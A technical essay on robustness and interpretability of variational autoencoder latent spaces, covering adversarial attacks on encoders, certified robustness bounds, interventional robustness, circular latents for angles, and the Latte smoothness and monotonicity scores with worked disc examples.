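The ordinary VAE scored 0.0% under attack on all 17 attributes. The smooth encoder did much better on some of them and scored almost as well as the ordinary VAE on undisturbed pictures, but its best results probably overstate its robustness. Only about 2% of the faces in CelebA are bald, so a classifier that nearly always answers "not bald" is usually right, and its answer is hard to change. Nearly half the faces are smiling, and on that attribute the smooth encoder gave almost no protection. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ordinary VAE had the same advantage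 and still scored zero.

The attacks also looked different. Against the ordinary VAE, a disturbance that changed the answer about a moustache had no visible structure, whereas the successful disturbance against the smooth encoder resembled a beard drawn on the face. A person might well agree that a drawn-on beard should change the code.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The method searches for the disturbance that most damages the redrawn picture, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. It then trains the encoder to give the disturbed picture a code from which the decoder can redraw the original. An "originality" term keeps the codes of clean pictures close to the old ones, because the rest of Stable Diffusion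 depends on them.

The main test used PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, three tools that add faint disturbances to a picture to stop image generators from editing or imitating it. Lee and colleagues edited 100 pictures with and without this protection and compared the results:

| Protection | Statistical distance, old encoder | Statistical distance, new encoder | Similarity, old encoder | Similarity, new encoder |
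|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

A lower distance and a higher similarity mean that the protection had less effect. A hundred pictures is a small sample for the statistical distance, but both measures agree for all three tools. The new encoder also did little harm to the redrawing of clean pictures. On the photograph collection ImageNet, it improved pixel accuracy and reduced the statistical distance between redrawn pictures and the originals from 3.71 to 3.09, while a perceptual error score worsened from 0.15 to 0.16. This balance depended on the originality term. Without it, the statistical distance on another collection rose from 7.92 to 15.46, well above the old encoder's 8.79.

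Lee and colleagues trained only the encoder and left the decoder frozen. A given latent vector therefore produces the same picture as before, and a traversal from it is no smoother, although they describe the result as a smoother latent space. Their experiment also shows that someone has to decide which disturbances "should not matter", because an artist who protects a picture with Glaze wants the disturbance to matter.

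### Decoder robustness

Disturbances can also affect the code directly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) studies deliberate attacks, in which an attacker looks for a small change to a code that ruins the decoded picture or turns it black. More often the disturbance is an accident, such as a small error from a second network that generates the codes.

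*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in text. Its autoencoder compresses four tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector, and a language model predicts the next vector instead of the next token. Ten numbers per vector were enough to recover over 99.9% of tokens. But a slight error in the vector could produce completely unrelated text, and training a language model on these vectors was practically impossible.

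They fixed this by adding a VAE's noise and KL term, enlarging the latent vector from 10 numbers to 128, and randomly deleting 15% of those numbers during training so that the code had to store information redundantly. The decoder then recovered over 99.9% of tokens under noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Both versions reconstructed text equally well without noise, so accurate reconstruction was not evidence of robustness.

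Image autoencoders often have the same weakness. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers usually set the KL weight β to about 0.000001 to keep pictures sharp. At such a low weight, almost nothing stops the reconstruction term from removing the noise, so training doesn't expose the decoder to codes that are slightly off.

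Li and colleagues replaced the KL term with a penalty of λ/σ², which grows steeply as the noise shrinks, and a mild limit on the size of the codes. If T is the decoder's local sensitivity, the sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian, the noise settles where the two pressures balance:

$$\sigma^2 T + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2} \;\text{ is smallest when }\; \sigma = \left(\frac{\lambda}{T}\right)^{1/4}$$

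The noise is half as large where the decoder is 16 times as sensitive. In the main comparison, the new penalty improved the quality score of generated images from about 23 with the usual KL term to 18.90 (lower is better).

More noise alone doesn't explain the gain. With β = 1, the ordinary KL term gave a noise variance of 0.07, about the same as the 0.06 under the new penalty, but its quality score was still 23.18. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to how their noise adapts to the decoder's sensitivity. That is plausible, but the comparison covers noise levels and image quality, not how far the output moves after a nudge of a given size.

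### Guarantees for the whole path

One can also disturb the input and look only at the final output. In a VAE, the noise in the code changes the output even when nothing disturbs the input. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore define robustness through probability. A model f is r-robust to a disturbance δ of the input x if

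$$P\big(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le r\big) > P\big(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| > r\big)$$

In words, the output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r. The margin of robustness is the size up to which this holds for every disturbance, whatever its direction. For small disturbances, Camuto and colleagues show that the margin is at least about

$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_E\|}$$

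Here σ_min is the smallest noise level in the code, J_E is the encoder's Jacobian, and p is the probability that an undisturbed picture's output stays within r of the output for the centre of its cloud. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ_min = 0.1, a Jacobian norm of 0.5 and p = 0.98, the margin is about 0.41. If p is 0.6 instead, the margin drops to about 0.05.

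Noise therefore helps up to a point. It widens the margin directly, but it also scatters the outputs and lowers p, and the margin disappears once p falls to one half. On handwritten digits, raising β increased the noise, reduced the encoder's Jacobian and widened the margin, until β became so large that reconstruction failed. Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, explain part of the benefit: noise in the code acts as a soft limit on the decoder's Lipschitz constant (its greatest steepness), and noise in the input does the same for the encoder. But noise in the code also reduces detail. When they trained VAEs to redraw a rippling curve, more noise in the code left fewer fine ripples in the output.

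A soft limit gives no guarantee before training, so Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, imposed hard ones. Without noise, the argument takes one line. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant is b and the decoder's is a, a disturbance of length ‖δ‖ moves the code by at most b‖δ‖ and the output by at most ab‖δ‖. With a fixed noise vector σ, the output stays within r with a probability above ε for every disturbance shorter than

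$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

provided that the quantity under the root is positive. (A second formula sometimes gives a larger margin.) To enforce the limits, Barrett and colleagues restrict every layer of the networks, because the constants of successive layers multiply. In a three-layer network with an overall limit of 8, each layer may stretch distances by a factor of at most 2.

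With a = b = 5, r = 8, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, which are values from the experiments on handwritten digits, the guaranteed margin is 0.22. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that permits a single pixel to change by about a fifth of the range. The output, by contrast, may change by as much as if 64 of a picture's 784 pixels turned from white to black. With a = b = 10, the margin shrinks to 0.05.

The guarantee holds, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often loose. The margins they estimated by attacking the models were always larger than the guaranteed ones. An attack can miss the worst disturbance, however, so the true margin lies between the two. They also warn that defences without guarantees have failed against stronger attacks in other kinds of model, which is a reason for caution about smooth encoders and the method of Lee and colleagues.

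The useful Lipschitz constants were between about 5 and 10. Below that range reconstructions became too poor, and above it the models were no more robust than ordinary VAEs. The restricted models' codes also spread far beyond the prior, and increasing β reduced this spread.

r-robustness is of limited use for interpretation because it concerns the output and not the code. If the decoder ignores a latent dimension, the encoder can change that dimension wildly without changing the picture, and anyone who reads the dimension will be misled.

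### Interventional robustness

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, start from a robot that has to grasp objects. It needs to know their shape, and a change of colour shouldn't affect the numbers it uses for shape. Their interventional robustness score tests this for one latent dimension and the factor it is supposed to track:

$$\mathrm{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_g\big[\max_h |m(g) - m(g,h)|\big]}{\max_{g,h} |m - m(g,h)|}$$

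Here g is the value of the tracked factor and h is a setting of all the others. The average code is m(g,h) when all factors are fixed, m(g) when only the tracked factor is fixed, and m when none are. The numerator is the largest shift the other factors can cause, averaged over the values of the tracked factor. The denominator is the largest shift any combination of factors can cause. A score of 1 means the other factors have no effect.

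In the disc example, if a dimension encodes r + p and radius is the tracked factor, position can shift the code by up to 3 from its average while the radius is fixed. With nothing fixed, the largest shift is 6, so the score is 0.5. A dimension that encodes r alone scores 1.

"Interventional" means that the experimenter sets the other factors instead of selecting examples. If a 3D printer makes cubes mostly in red, the red objects in a data set differ from the rest in shape as well as colour. Anyone comparing the two groups would mistake an effect of shape for an effect of colour.

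Suter and colleagues trained five kinds of VAE, each with ten latent dimensions, on pictures of simple shapes. In one kind, DIP-VAE, one dimension tracked the size of the shape almost linearly on average. It ranked in the top 18% on a standard score of how useful a dimension is for predicting only one factor and in the top 33% on a score of how much information it shares with only one factor, but in the bottom 4% on interventional robustness. Changing the shape's horizontal position, vertical position or orientation could shift the dimension considerably while the size stayed the same. The standard scores did not reflect this because they relate the dimension to one factor at a time, and these shifts were noisy and partly caused by several factors together.

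The models' rankings also differed between the two scores. DIP-VAE came first of five on the prediction score but fourth on robustness, while β-TCVAE came first on robustness and last on prediction. The robustness score uses the worst case, so a single unusual combination of factors can lower it, whereas the other scores reflect typical behaviour. Suter and colleagues recommend using both kinds of score.

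### Labels need robustness, but robustness does not supply them

If someone labels the DIP-VAE dimension "size", a reader who sees its value rise will conclude that the shape has grown, when it may only have moved sideways. The label is then wrong for that pair of pictures, even if the dimension correlates well with size on average. Reading a code therefore requires encoder robustness and interventional robustness. Using a code to produce a chosen output requires decoder robustness, because without it a small error in the setting can produce a very different output.

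Similar failures occur in language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated new texts that shared the meaning-related properties of these activating texts and checked whether the feature responded. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to respond, even though human judges confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. A label such as "texts about cooking" would be misleading for a feature that fails to activate on many recipes.

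How much robustness a label needs depends on its use. A shift equivalent to 0.01 in radius does no harm if the label only has to separate small discs from large ones. Deliberate attacks are a severe test, because a disturbance that takes a computer search to find will rarely occur by accident. Even if a label is usually right, a successful attack shows that the code depends on something the label leaves out, and a reader can't tell when that has changed.

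The converse fails, because a robust code can be unreadable. The simplest case is an encoder that gives every picture the same code, which no disturbance can move and which carries no information. More interesting cases keep all the information. Suter and colleagues note that one can apply any reversible transformation to the codes, undo it before decoding, and get exactly the same reconstructions. Take a code whose two numbers are radius and position, and rotate it by 45 degrees:

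$$z_1 = \frac{r + p}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{r - p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Rotation preserves all distances, so it leaves encoder and decoder robustness unchanged. But neither number in the code now represents radius or position, and the interventional score for radius falls from 1 to 0.5. The redundancy that Shao and colleagues built into their text codes may have a similar effect, since it spreads information over many numbers so that no single number has its own meaning.

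A model can have a perfect interventional score and still be hard to interpret. Suppose that discs have radii from 1 to 6, and that an encoder gives them the codes 4, 1, 6, 2, 3 and 5 respectively. The encoder ignores position and stray pixels, and the decoder draws the size whose code is nearest, so small changes to the code don't change the disc. The model is robust in all three senses. Yet a person who moves the code from 1 to 6 sees discs of radius 2, 4, 5, 1, 6 and 3. They could memorise six entries, but memorising hundreds would be impractical, because knowing some entries doesn't help in guessing the rest.

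## What monotonic traversal means and why it is wanted

A monotonic traversal rules out the disorder of the scrambled disc code. The usual argument for monotonicity works well for sizes and counts but fails for angles and categories.

### Strict and weak monotonicity

Let a(α) be the attribute measured on the output after a move of size α along the chosen direction. The traversal is strictly increasing if

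$$\alpha_1 < \alpha_2 \;\Rightarrow\; a(\alpha_1) < a(\alpha_2)$$

and weakly increasing if the last sign is ≤ instead of <. Decreasing traversals reverse the last sign. "Monotonic" covers both directions, since a user who finds that a slider works backwards can simply turn it round.

The even decoder and the gentle curve are strictly monotonic, and the step decoder is weakly monotonic. A decoder that ignores the latent dimension is also weakly monotonic, so weak monotonicity means little unless the attribute changes by a useful amount overall.

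Some attributes can be at most weakly monotonic. *GLSR-VAE* (Hadjeres, Nielsen and Pachet, 2017) used the number of notes played as the attribute for two-bar melodies in the style of Bach's chorales. The latent vector can move by any amount, but the note count changes only in whole steps, such as from seven to eight, so it has to stay constant over some stretches.

### Every starting point or the average

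A direction can increase an attribute from one starting point and decrease it from another. Here are two invented traversals along the same latent dimension, with different values in the other dimensions:

| Latent value | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, first start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Radius, second start | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |

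The mean rises at every step, but a user who moves right from the second starting point to get a bigger disc gets a smaller one. A label such as "right means bigger" is therefore reliable only if the traversal is monotonic from every starting point that users are likely to encounter.

Medians can hide reversals too. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE on 794,403 molecules written as strings of symbols. For each chemical property, they then fitted a linear probe, a formula w·z + b that predicts the property from the latent vector z. Moving along w raises the prediction at a constant rate by construction. The property of the decoded molecule may not rise, because the decoder is nonlinear and can turn different latent vectors into the same molecule. Their monotonic traversal hypothesis, stated in the weak form, is that the property does rise.

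One study moved 50 random molecules along each latent direction and plotted the median property at every step, with a band for the middle half of the molecules. The median rose clearly for six properties, including the number of non-hydrogen atoms and the polar surface area. This is good evidence that the directions work for a typical molecule, but a rising band doesn't show that individual molecules follow it. Suppose three molecules have the values 0, 5, 2; 2, 1, 6; and 4, 3, 4 over three steps. The lowest, middle and highest values all rise by 1 at each step, yet all three traversals reverse. Real decoders are unlikely to behave this badly, but counting reversals separately for each molecule would check this directly.

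A single starting point reveals even less. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, studied a VAE that generates highway manoeuvres for testing driver-assistance systems. They started their traversals from the average of the training codes. To see what this can miss, take a decoder that draws a disc of radius

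$$r = 3 + \tfrac{1}{4}\, z_1 (1 + z_2)$$

From the average code, where both coordinates are 0, moving z₁ from −3 to 3 increases the radius steadily from 2.25 to 3.75. The mean radius over random starting points rises in the same way. But if z₂ is below −1, as in about 16% of draws from a standard normal prior, increasing z₁ shrinks the disc.

Hadjeres and colleagues came closer to testing every starting point. They trained the first of their latent space's 12 dimensions to increase the number of notes. They then plotted the count over the plane formed by the first two dimensions, with the other ten set to zero. The count increased along every horizontal line, whereas a model without the extra training showed no predictable pattern. Each line has a different starting point, though all the lines lie in one plane.

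### The argument from readability

The case for monotonic traversal has four premises:

1. A person wants to read a factor's value from a latent coordinate, and to set the factor by choosing the coordinate.
2. For this, different coordinates must give different values of the factor.
3. The factor changes continuously as the coordinate moves along an interval.
4. A continuous function on an interval that never repeats a value is strictly monotonic.

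The traversal has to be strictly monotonic, because otherwise it would either repeat a value or jump.

The fourth premise is a theorem, and its proof needs only the intermediate value theorem: a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other is zero somewhere in between. Let f(z) be the factor's value at coordinate z, and suppose that f is continuous and never repeats a value but is not strictly monotonic. Then f must rise between some pair of points x₁ < x₂ and fall between some other pair y₁ < y₂. Now slide the first pair over to the second as t goes from 0 to 1:

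$$p(t) = (1-t)\,x_1 + t\,y_1, \qquad q(t) = (1-t)\,x_2 + t\,y_2$$

The point p always stays to the left of q. The difference f(q) − f(p) changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some moment it is zero. At that moment f has the same value at two different points, which contradicts the assumption that f never repeats a value.

The rise-and-fall decoder illustrates the proof. As the pair of points −3 and −2 slides to 2 and 3, the difference in radius goes from +2 to −2. It is zero halfway, at −0.5 and 0.5, where both points give a disc of radius 5.

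The second premise is weaker than it looks. The rise-and-fall decoder draws a disc of radius 4 at both −1 and 1, but a person with a chart can still read the radius from the coordinate, and can use either setting to get that disc. Comparing, averaging and interpolating codes do require a coordinate along which the radius never repeats. With this decoder, different codes can produce discs of the same size, and averaging −1 and 1 gives 0, where the disc has radius 6 instead of 4.

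The first premise depends on whether a person or a program is using the latent space. Elabid and colleagues tried to predict the number of bridgehead atoms (atoms where rings join in certain molecules). A linear probe explained 15% of the variation and a small neural network explained 79%, so the information is there, but mostly not along one straight direction. A program can use it in that form, but a person moving a slider along one direction needs the information to lie mostly along that direction.

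A linear probe can also predict a property without giving a reliable way to control it. The probe explained 64% of the variation in an estimate of how hard a molecule is to synthesise, but along its direction, molecules near the starting point stayed easier to make and distant ones became harder. The estimate seems to have depended more on the distance travelled than on the direction. Ring counts also changed less regularly than the six successful properties. Elabid and colleagues attribute this to rings being discrete, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the number of non-hydrogen atoms is also a whole number and rose clearly. Perhaps it matters that molecules have far fewer rings than atoms, so each change is a larger share of the range.

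### What a user gains

The simplest benefit is that the direction of the effect stays the same. If a push to the right makes one disc bigger, it makes every disc bigger, so the user has one rule to remember. Mammen and colleagues want to give test engineers a guide that would list, for each latent dimension and physical quantity, whether the response has a consistent direction, whether it is straight or curved, and how much a small nudge changes the manoeuvre. Doubling the nudge doubles the change when the response is straight. A curved response needs a correction, but each target still has only one setting as long as the response is monotonic.

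If the coordinate follows size from every starting point, a user can also rank discs by their codes without knowing the radius each code represents. The ranking is the same whether size is measured by radius or area, because the two rise together and a traversal that is monotonic in one is monotonic in the other. Stretching the slider unevenly doesn't change the order either. Monotonicity is more robust than even speed in this respect, since both changes can make an even speed uneven.

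Monotonicity also helps a user find a setting by trial and error. Suppose that someone wants a disc of radius 4 from the gentle-curve decoder, whose radii follow the formula 0.4n + 0.1n² with n = z + 3. They can try the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat:

| Try | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent value | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.875 | 1.6875 |
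| Radius | 2.10 | 3.83 | 4.86 | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Next move | right | right | left | left | left |

This method, called bisection, halves the remaining range each time, so ten tries narrow a range of 6 down to about 0.006. It finds a setting that gives the target radius on any continuous traversal that starts below the target and ends above it, even if the radius rises and falls along the way. Strict monotonicity guarantees that this setting is the only one. It also means that the two ends of the slider show the smallest and largest radii the decoder can draw along the traversal. The rise-and-fall decoder draws an empty picture at both ends, so a user who checked only the ends would conclude that it cannot draw a disc. With the step decoder, bisection closes in on the jump and never produces a disc of radius 4, because weak monotonicity doesn't guarantee that every intermediate value exists.

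### Disentanglement without order

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) state in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* that a latent dimension can control only one factor without controlling it monotonically. They split disentanglement into two conditions. A dimension is consistent with a factor such as size if the size never changes while that dimension stays fixed, whatever the others do. It is restricted to size if moving it changes only the size. Their illustration shows size growing steadily along the dimension, but they add that neither condition involves monotonicity.

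Scrambling a perfectly disentangled decoder confirms this. Let one dimension control the radius evenly and another control the position, with latent values drawn evenly from −3 to 3. Now cut the radius slider into six pieces and rearrange them:

| Latent value | −3 to −2 | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius before | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
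| Radius after | 3–4 | 0–1 | 5–6 | 1–2 | 4–5 | 2–3 |

The slider still determines the radius and affects nothing else. All sizes are as common as before. Both conditions hold exactly, but the sizes are no longer in order along the slider, and the radius jumps at each of the five joins.

The jumps are not an accident of the example. Under further assumptions, among them that the output determines every factor, Shu and colleagues derive that the factor S is an invertible function of its latent dimension Z:

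$$S = f(Z)$$

An invertible function never repeats a value. If it is also continuous, and the dimension is an interval, the theorem above makes it strictly monotonic. Disentanglement alone therefore doesn't supply order, but disentanglement in this full sense together with continuity does, at least for a factor that is a single number. Since neural decoders for images are practically always continuous, a scramble like this one is more a warning about the definition than a likely result of training. (The rise-and-fall decoder meets both of the original conditions and is continuous, but it isn't invertible.)

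A monotonic traversal can also change several factors at once. Elabid and colleagues found that polar surface area and the number of atoms that can accept a hydrogen bond each increased clearly along their own directions. These directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction, so moving along one should usually raise both properties. The two properties had a correlation of 0.80 in the data. The directions therefore reflect the chemistry, but they don't let a user change one property alone.

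### Angles and weekdays

The argument from readability assumes that the factor's values lie along a line. Angles don't, because a full turn leads back to the start.

No continuous encoder can give every angle its own position on a line. The proof again uses the intermediate value theorem. Let c(θ) be the code for an object turned by the angle θ, and compare opposite orientations:

$$h(\theta) = c(\theta + 180^\circ) - c(\theta)$$

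After half a turn the two orientations have swapped places, so h(180°) = −h(0°). Either h(0°) is zero, or h changes sign and must be zero somewhere in between. In both cases, two opposite orientations have the same code, which an encoder can avoid only by being discontinuous.

The usual code for rotation, an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, jumps at zero. Objects turned by 359° and 1° look almost identical, but their codes differ by 358, and the average of the codes is 180, which is the opposite orientation. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) uses this jump to explain why such codes are awkward for training neural networks. The jump isn't a problem for the decoder, because a slider from 0 to 360 can turn the object steadily and its two ends give the same picture. A slider for rotation can therefore be monotonic, but the encoder that supplies its starting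 position must jump somewhere.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, turned this into a definition. A representation consists of a map g from rotations to codes and a map f back again, such that f(g(x)) = x for every rotation x. It is continuous if g is continuous. The single angle fails, but two coordinates pass:

$$g(\theta) = (\cos\theta,\; \sin\theta)$$

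The codes for 359° and 1° are now 0.035 apart, while opposite orientations are 2 apart. The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues apparently learned this kind of code without supervision. Neither coordinate is monotonic, however. As the object makes a full turn, the cosine falls from 1 to −1 and then rises back to 1. A test for monotonic traversal would fail both coordinates, although together they represent the angle perfectly. A loop still has a local order, in which every small step round the circle turns the object the same way, so the right control for it is a dial.

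Zhou and colleagues show that a continuous representation of three-dimensional rotations needs at least five numbers. This rules out common representations such as Euler angles (three successive turns) and quaternions (four numbers). They built continuous representations with five and six numbers. The six-number version keeps the first two columns of the 3 × 3 rotation matrix, which determine the third. To compare representations, they trained a network to encode rotations, decoded the codes with a fixed formula, and tested the result on 100,000 random rotations. With five or six numbers, no error exceeded 2°. With the older representations, most errors were below 25°, but some reached 180°. An average error would understate this problem because the worst failures occur at particular rotations.

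The days of the week also form a loop. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, Sunday and the following Monday are six apart, while every other pair of neighbouring days is one apart. If the days are instead seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, all neighbours are 0.87 apart. Some language models arrange the days this way.

### Building a circle into the latent space

An ordinary VAE can place its codes in a ring, but the KL term collapses the ring if β is large enough, as van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology*. They therefore make one latent dimension a circle from the start. The encoder produces two numbers, scales them to length 1 and converts them to an angle. The prior is uniform around the circle, and the decoder receives the angle's cosine and sine.

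They tested this on 180,000 pictures of rotated handwritten sixes and sevens, using three latent dimensions. In the new model, twelve steps round the circle gave recognisable digits at every angle and returned smoothly to the start, which the ordinary VAE didn't manage. The mismatch between code distances and true distances was 0.625 for the ordinary VAE, 0.501 with a circular dimension, and 0.325 when training also tied some pictures to prescribed angles. Only the drop to 0.501 isolates the effect of the circle, because the third model had extra information about the angles. That information is still useful to a person, because without it the zero angle could be anywhere on the circle.

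De Haan and Falorsi (2018) prove in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* that even an encoder that maps onto a circle must break somewhere. In the construction above, the break is at the point (0, 0), which has no direction and so no angle. This does no harm as long as no real picture is mapped to that point, but it can interfere with training. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained encoders of this type on pictures of a rotating L-shaped block. In two of three illustrated runs, the codes formed a figure of eight that crossed itself near (0, 0). After the codes were scaled to length 1, half of the orientations lay on one arc and half on another, with a jump between them.

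Such an encoder reconstructs nearly all the pictures, so correcting it would reduce the training error only slightly. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that gradual changes to the network cannot turn a figure of eight into a circle without giving two orientations the same code on the way. Real training moves in small jumps, so it can sometimes escape the figure of eight, but this may take a long time. A circular latent space therefore allows a faithful dial but does not guarantee that training will find one.

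Symmetric objects cause a deeper problem. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, consider an equilateral triangle with a tiny mark on one corner. A turn of 120° barely changes the picture, but the part of the code that stores the angle has to move a third of the way round, however faint the mark is. They prove that no continuous encoder can give such a transformation its own part of the code for all possible images. The theorem covers any finite set of transformations that form a group, such as turns in equal steps.

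In their experiments, three kinds of VAE learned a dimension that mostly rotated the digit 4, but they failed when trained on all ten digits. The theorem suggests that problems are likely near symmetric images, but it doesn't prove that this failure was inevitable, since it concerns perfect disentanglement over every possible image. Van Hulst and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing sixes and sevens, which have no rotational symmetry. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Xiang and Li, 2020) raises the same difficulty for three-dimensional rotations, where symmetry in the input can make even the higher-dimensional representations fail.

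Bouchacourt and colleagues propose dropping the separate coordinate for rotation. In their model, a rotation acts on the whole code by shifting its numbers round in blocks. The model learned to rotate simple shapes, which a model with a separate rotation part failed to do, but it needed pairs of rotated pictures for training and handles only a fixed number of steps. A person could still turn a shape by one step, but no coordinate would show its current angle. For an equilateral triangle this is no loss, because it looks the same after turning by 0°, 120° or 240°.

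### Categories with no order

Squares, ellipses and hearts have no natural order, so a traversal through them has no increasing or decreasing direction. One can number the shapes and treat the number as an attribute, but whether a traversal is monotonic then depends on the numbering. A traversal from square to ellipse to heart is monotonic under only two of the six possible numberings.

A coordinate can still be useful for categories. Mammen and colleagues reserved one latent dimension for six types of manoeuvre, such as a car cutting into the lane from the left or leaving it to the right. Each type has its own normal distribution along that dimension. An engineer who knows the six positions can read and set the type, but a higher value doesn't mean more of anything. Hadjeres and colleagues accordingly limit their method to attributes that are continuous or "discrete and ordered". Van Hulst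 and colleagues offer a separate kind of latent variable for categories, which can be used alongside ordinary numerical dimensions.

Monotonicity is meaningful again when applied to one category at a time. For example, the probability that a classifier calls the picture a heart can rise steadily along a traversal. One slider controlling such a probability is enough for two categories, such as smiling and not smiling. With three or more, each category needs its own slider, and the sliders cannot be independent because the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one must lower at least one of the others.

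## Scoring a traversal, with a worked example

*Latte* (Watcharasupat, Lee and Lerch, 2021) presents a software package that scores both smoothness and monotonicity. The scores track one attribute along one latent dimension, unlike perceptual path length, which averages over everything that changes in a picture. The scores come from *Controllable music* (Watcharasupat, 2021), a student project on controlling the timbre of generated musical notes.

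### The two Latte scores

Both scores start from readings of the attribute, a₁, a₂ and so on, at latent points a distance δ apart. The first-order latent-induced attribute difference is the change in the attribute per unit of latent distance, and the second-order difference is the change in the first:

$$D^{(1)}_k = \frac{a_{k+1} - a_k}{\delta}, \qquad D^{(2)}_k = \frac{D^{(1)}_{k+1} - D^{(1)}_k}{\delta}$$

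The first difference measures the slope of the attribute, and the second difference measures how quickly that slope changes. Seven points give six first differences and five second differences.

Monotonicity is the average sign of the first differences. A rise counts as +1 and a fall as −1, and the score ignores any difference no larger than a noise threshold ε:

$$M = \frac{\sum_{k:\,|D^{(1)}_k| > \epsilon} \operatorname{sgn}\big(D^{(1)}_k\big)}{\text{number of } k \text{ with } |D^{(1)}_k| > \epsilon}$$

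A score of 1 means that every counted step rises, −1 that every one falls, and 0 that rises and falls are equally common.

Smoothness compares the second differences with the spread of the first:

$$S = 1 - \frac{L\big(|D^{(2)}|\big)}{\big(\max D^{(1)} - \min D^{(1)}\big)/\delta}$$

L is the Lehmer mean, which Weisstein's *Lehmer Mean* defines as the sum of the pth powers divided by the sum of the (p − 1)th powers. Latte uses p = 2 by default, so L is the sum of the squares divided by the plain sum. This gives larger values more weight, so one sharp bend in a traversal counts for more than several slight ones. For example, the ordinary mean of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 is 2, but their Lehmer mean is 4.

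The vertical bars around the second differences are an addition to the formula, which appears without them in the paper and in Latte's documentation. The documentation doesn't mention absolute values either. Without absolute values, the rise-and-fall decoder would have a smoothness of 2, and the step decoder's Lehmer mean would be 72 divided by 0. A curve that steadily flattens would also score differently from its mirror image. R Documentation's *Lehmer mean* requires strictly positive numbers, which is another reason to remove the signs. Users can check whether the package takes absolute values by entering the rise-and-fall radii. The smoothness will be 0 if it does and 2 if it doesn't.

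### Scoring the four disc decoders

With a step of 1, the four decoders that draw a disc give these results:

| Decoder | First differences | Second differences, without signs | Monotonicity | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Gentle curve | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Step | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 6, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
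| Rise and fall | 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the gentle curve, the Lehmer mean is (5 × 0.04)/(5 × 0.2) = 0.2 and the first differences span 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the smoothness is 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8. For the step decoder, the Lehmer mean is (36 + 36)/(6 + 6) = 6 and the span is also 6, so the smoothness is 1 − 6/6 = 0. For rise and fall, the Lehmer mean is 16/4 = 4 and the span is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the smoothness is again 0. The even decoder gives 0/0.

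The step decoder has perfect monotonicity because the score excludes its five flat steps and the only remaining step is a rise. A decoder can also have high smoothness and low monotonicity. Suppose a decoder draws discs of radius 6 − ⅔z², which grow from 0 to 6 and then shrink back to 0. Its second differences are all the same size, so its smoothness is 0.8, as high as the gentle curve's, but its monotonicity is 0. A user of the slider therefore needs a paper to report both scores.

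A traversal with seven points cannot have a smoothness above 0.8. The absolute second differences sum to at least the span of the first differences (taking δ = 1), and the Lehmer mean is never below the ordinary mean, so with m second differences the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/m. With 61 points the maximum is 0.98, which the gentle curve also reaches. Smoothness scores are therefore comparable only between traversals with the same number of points.

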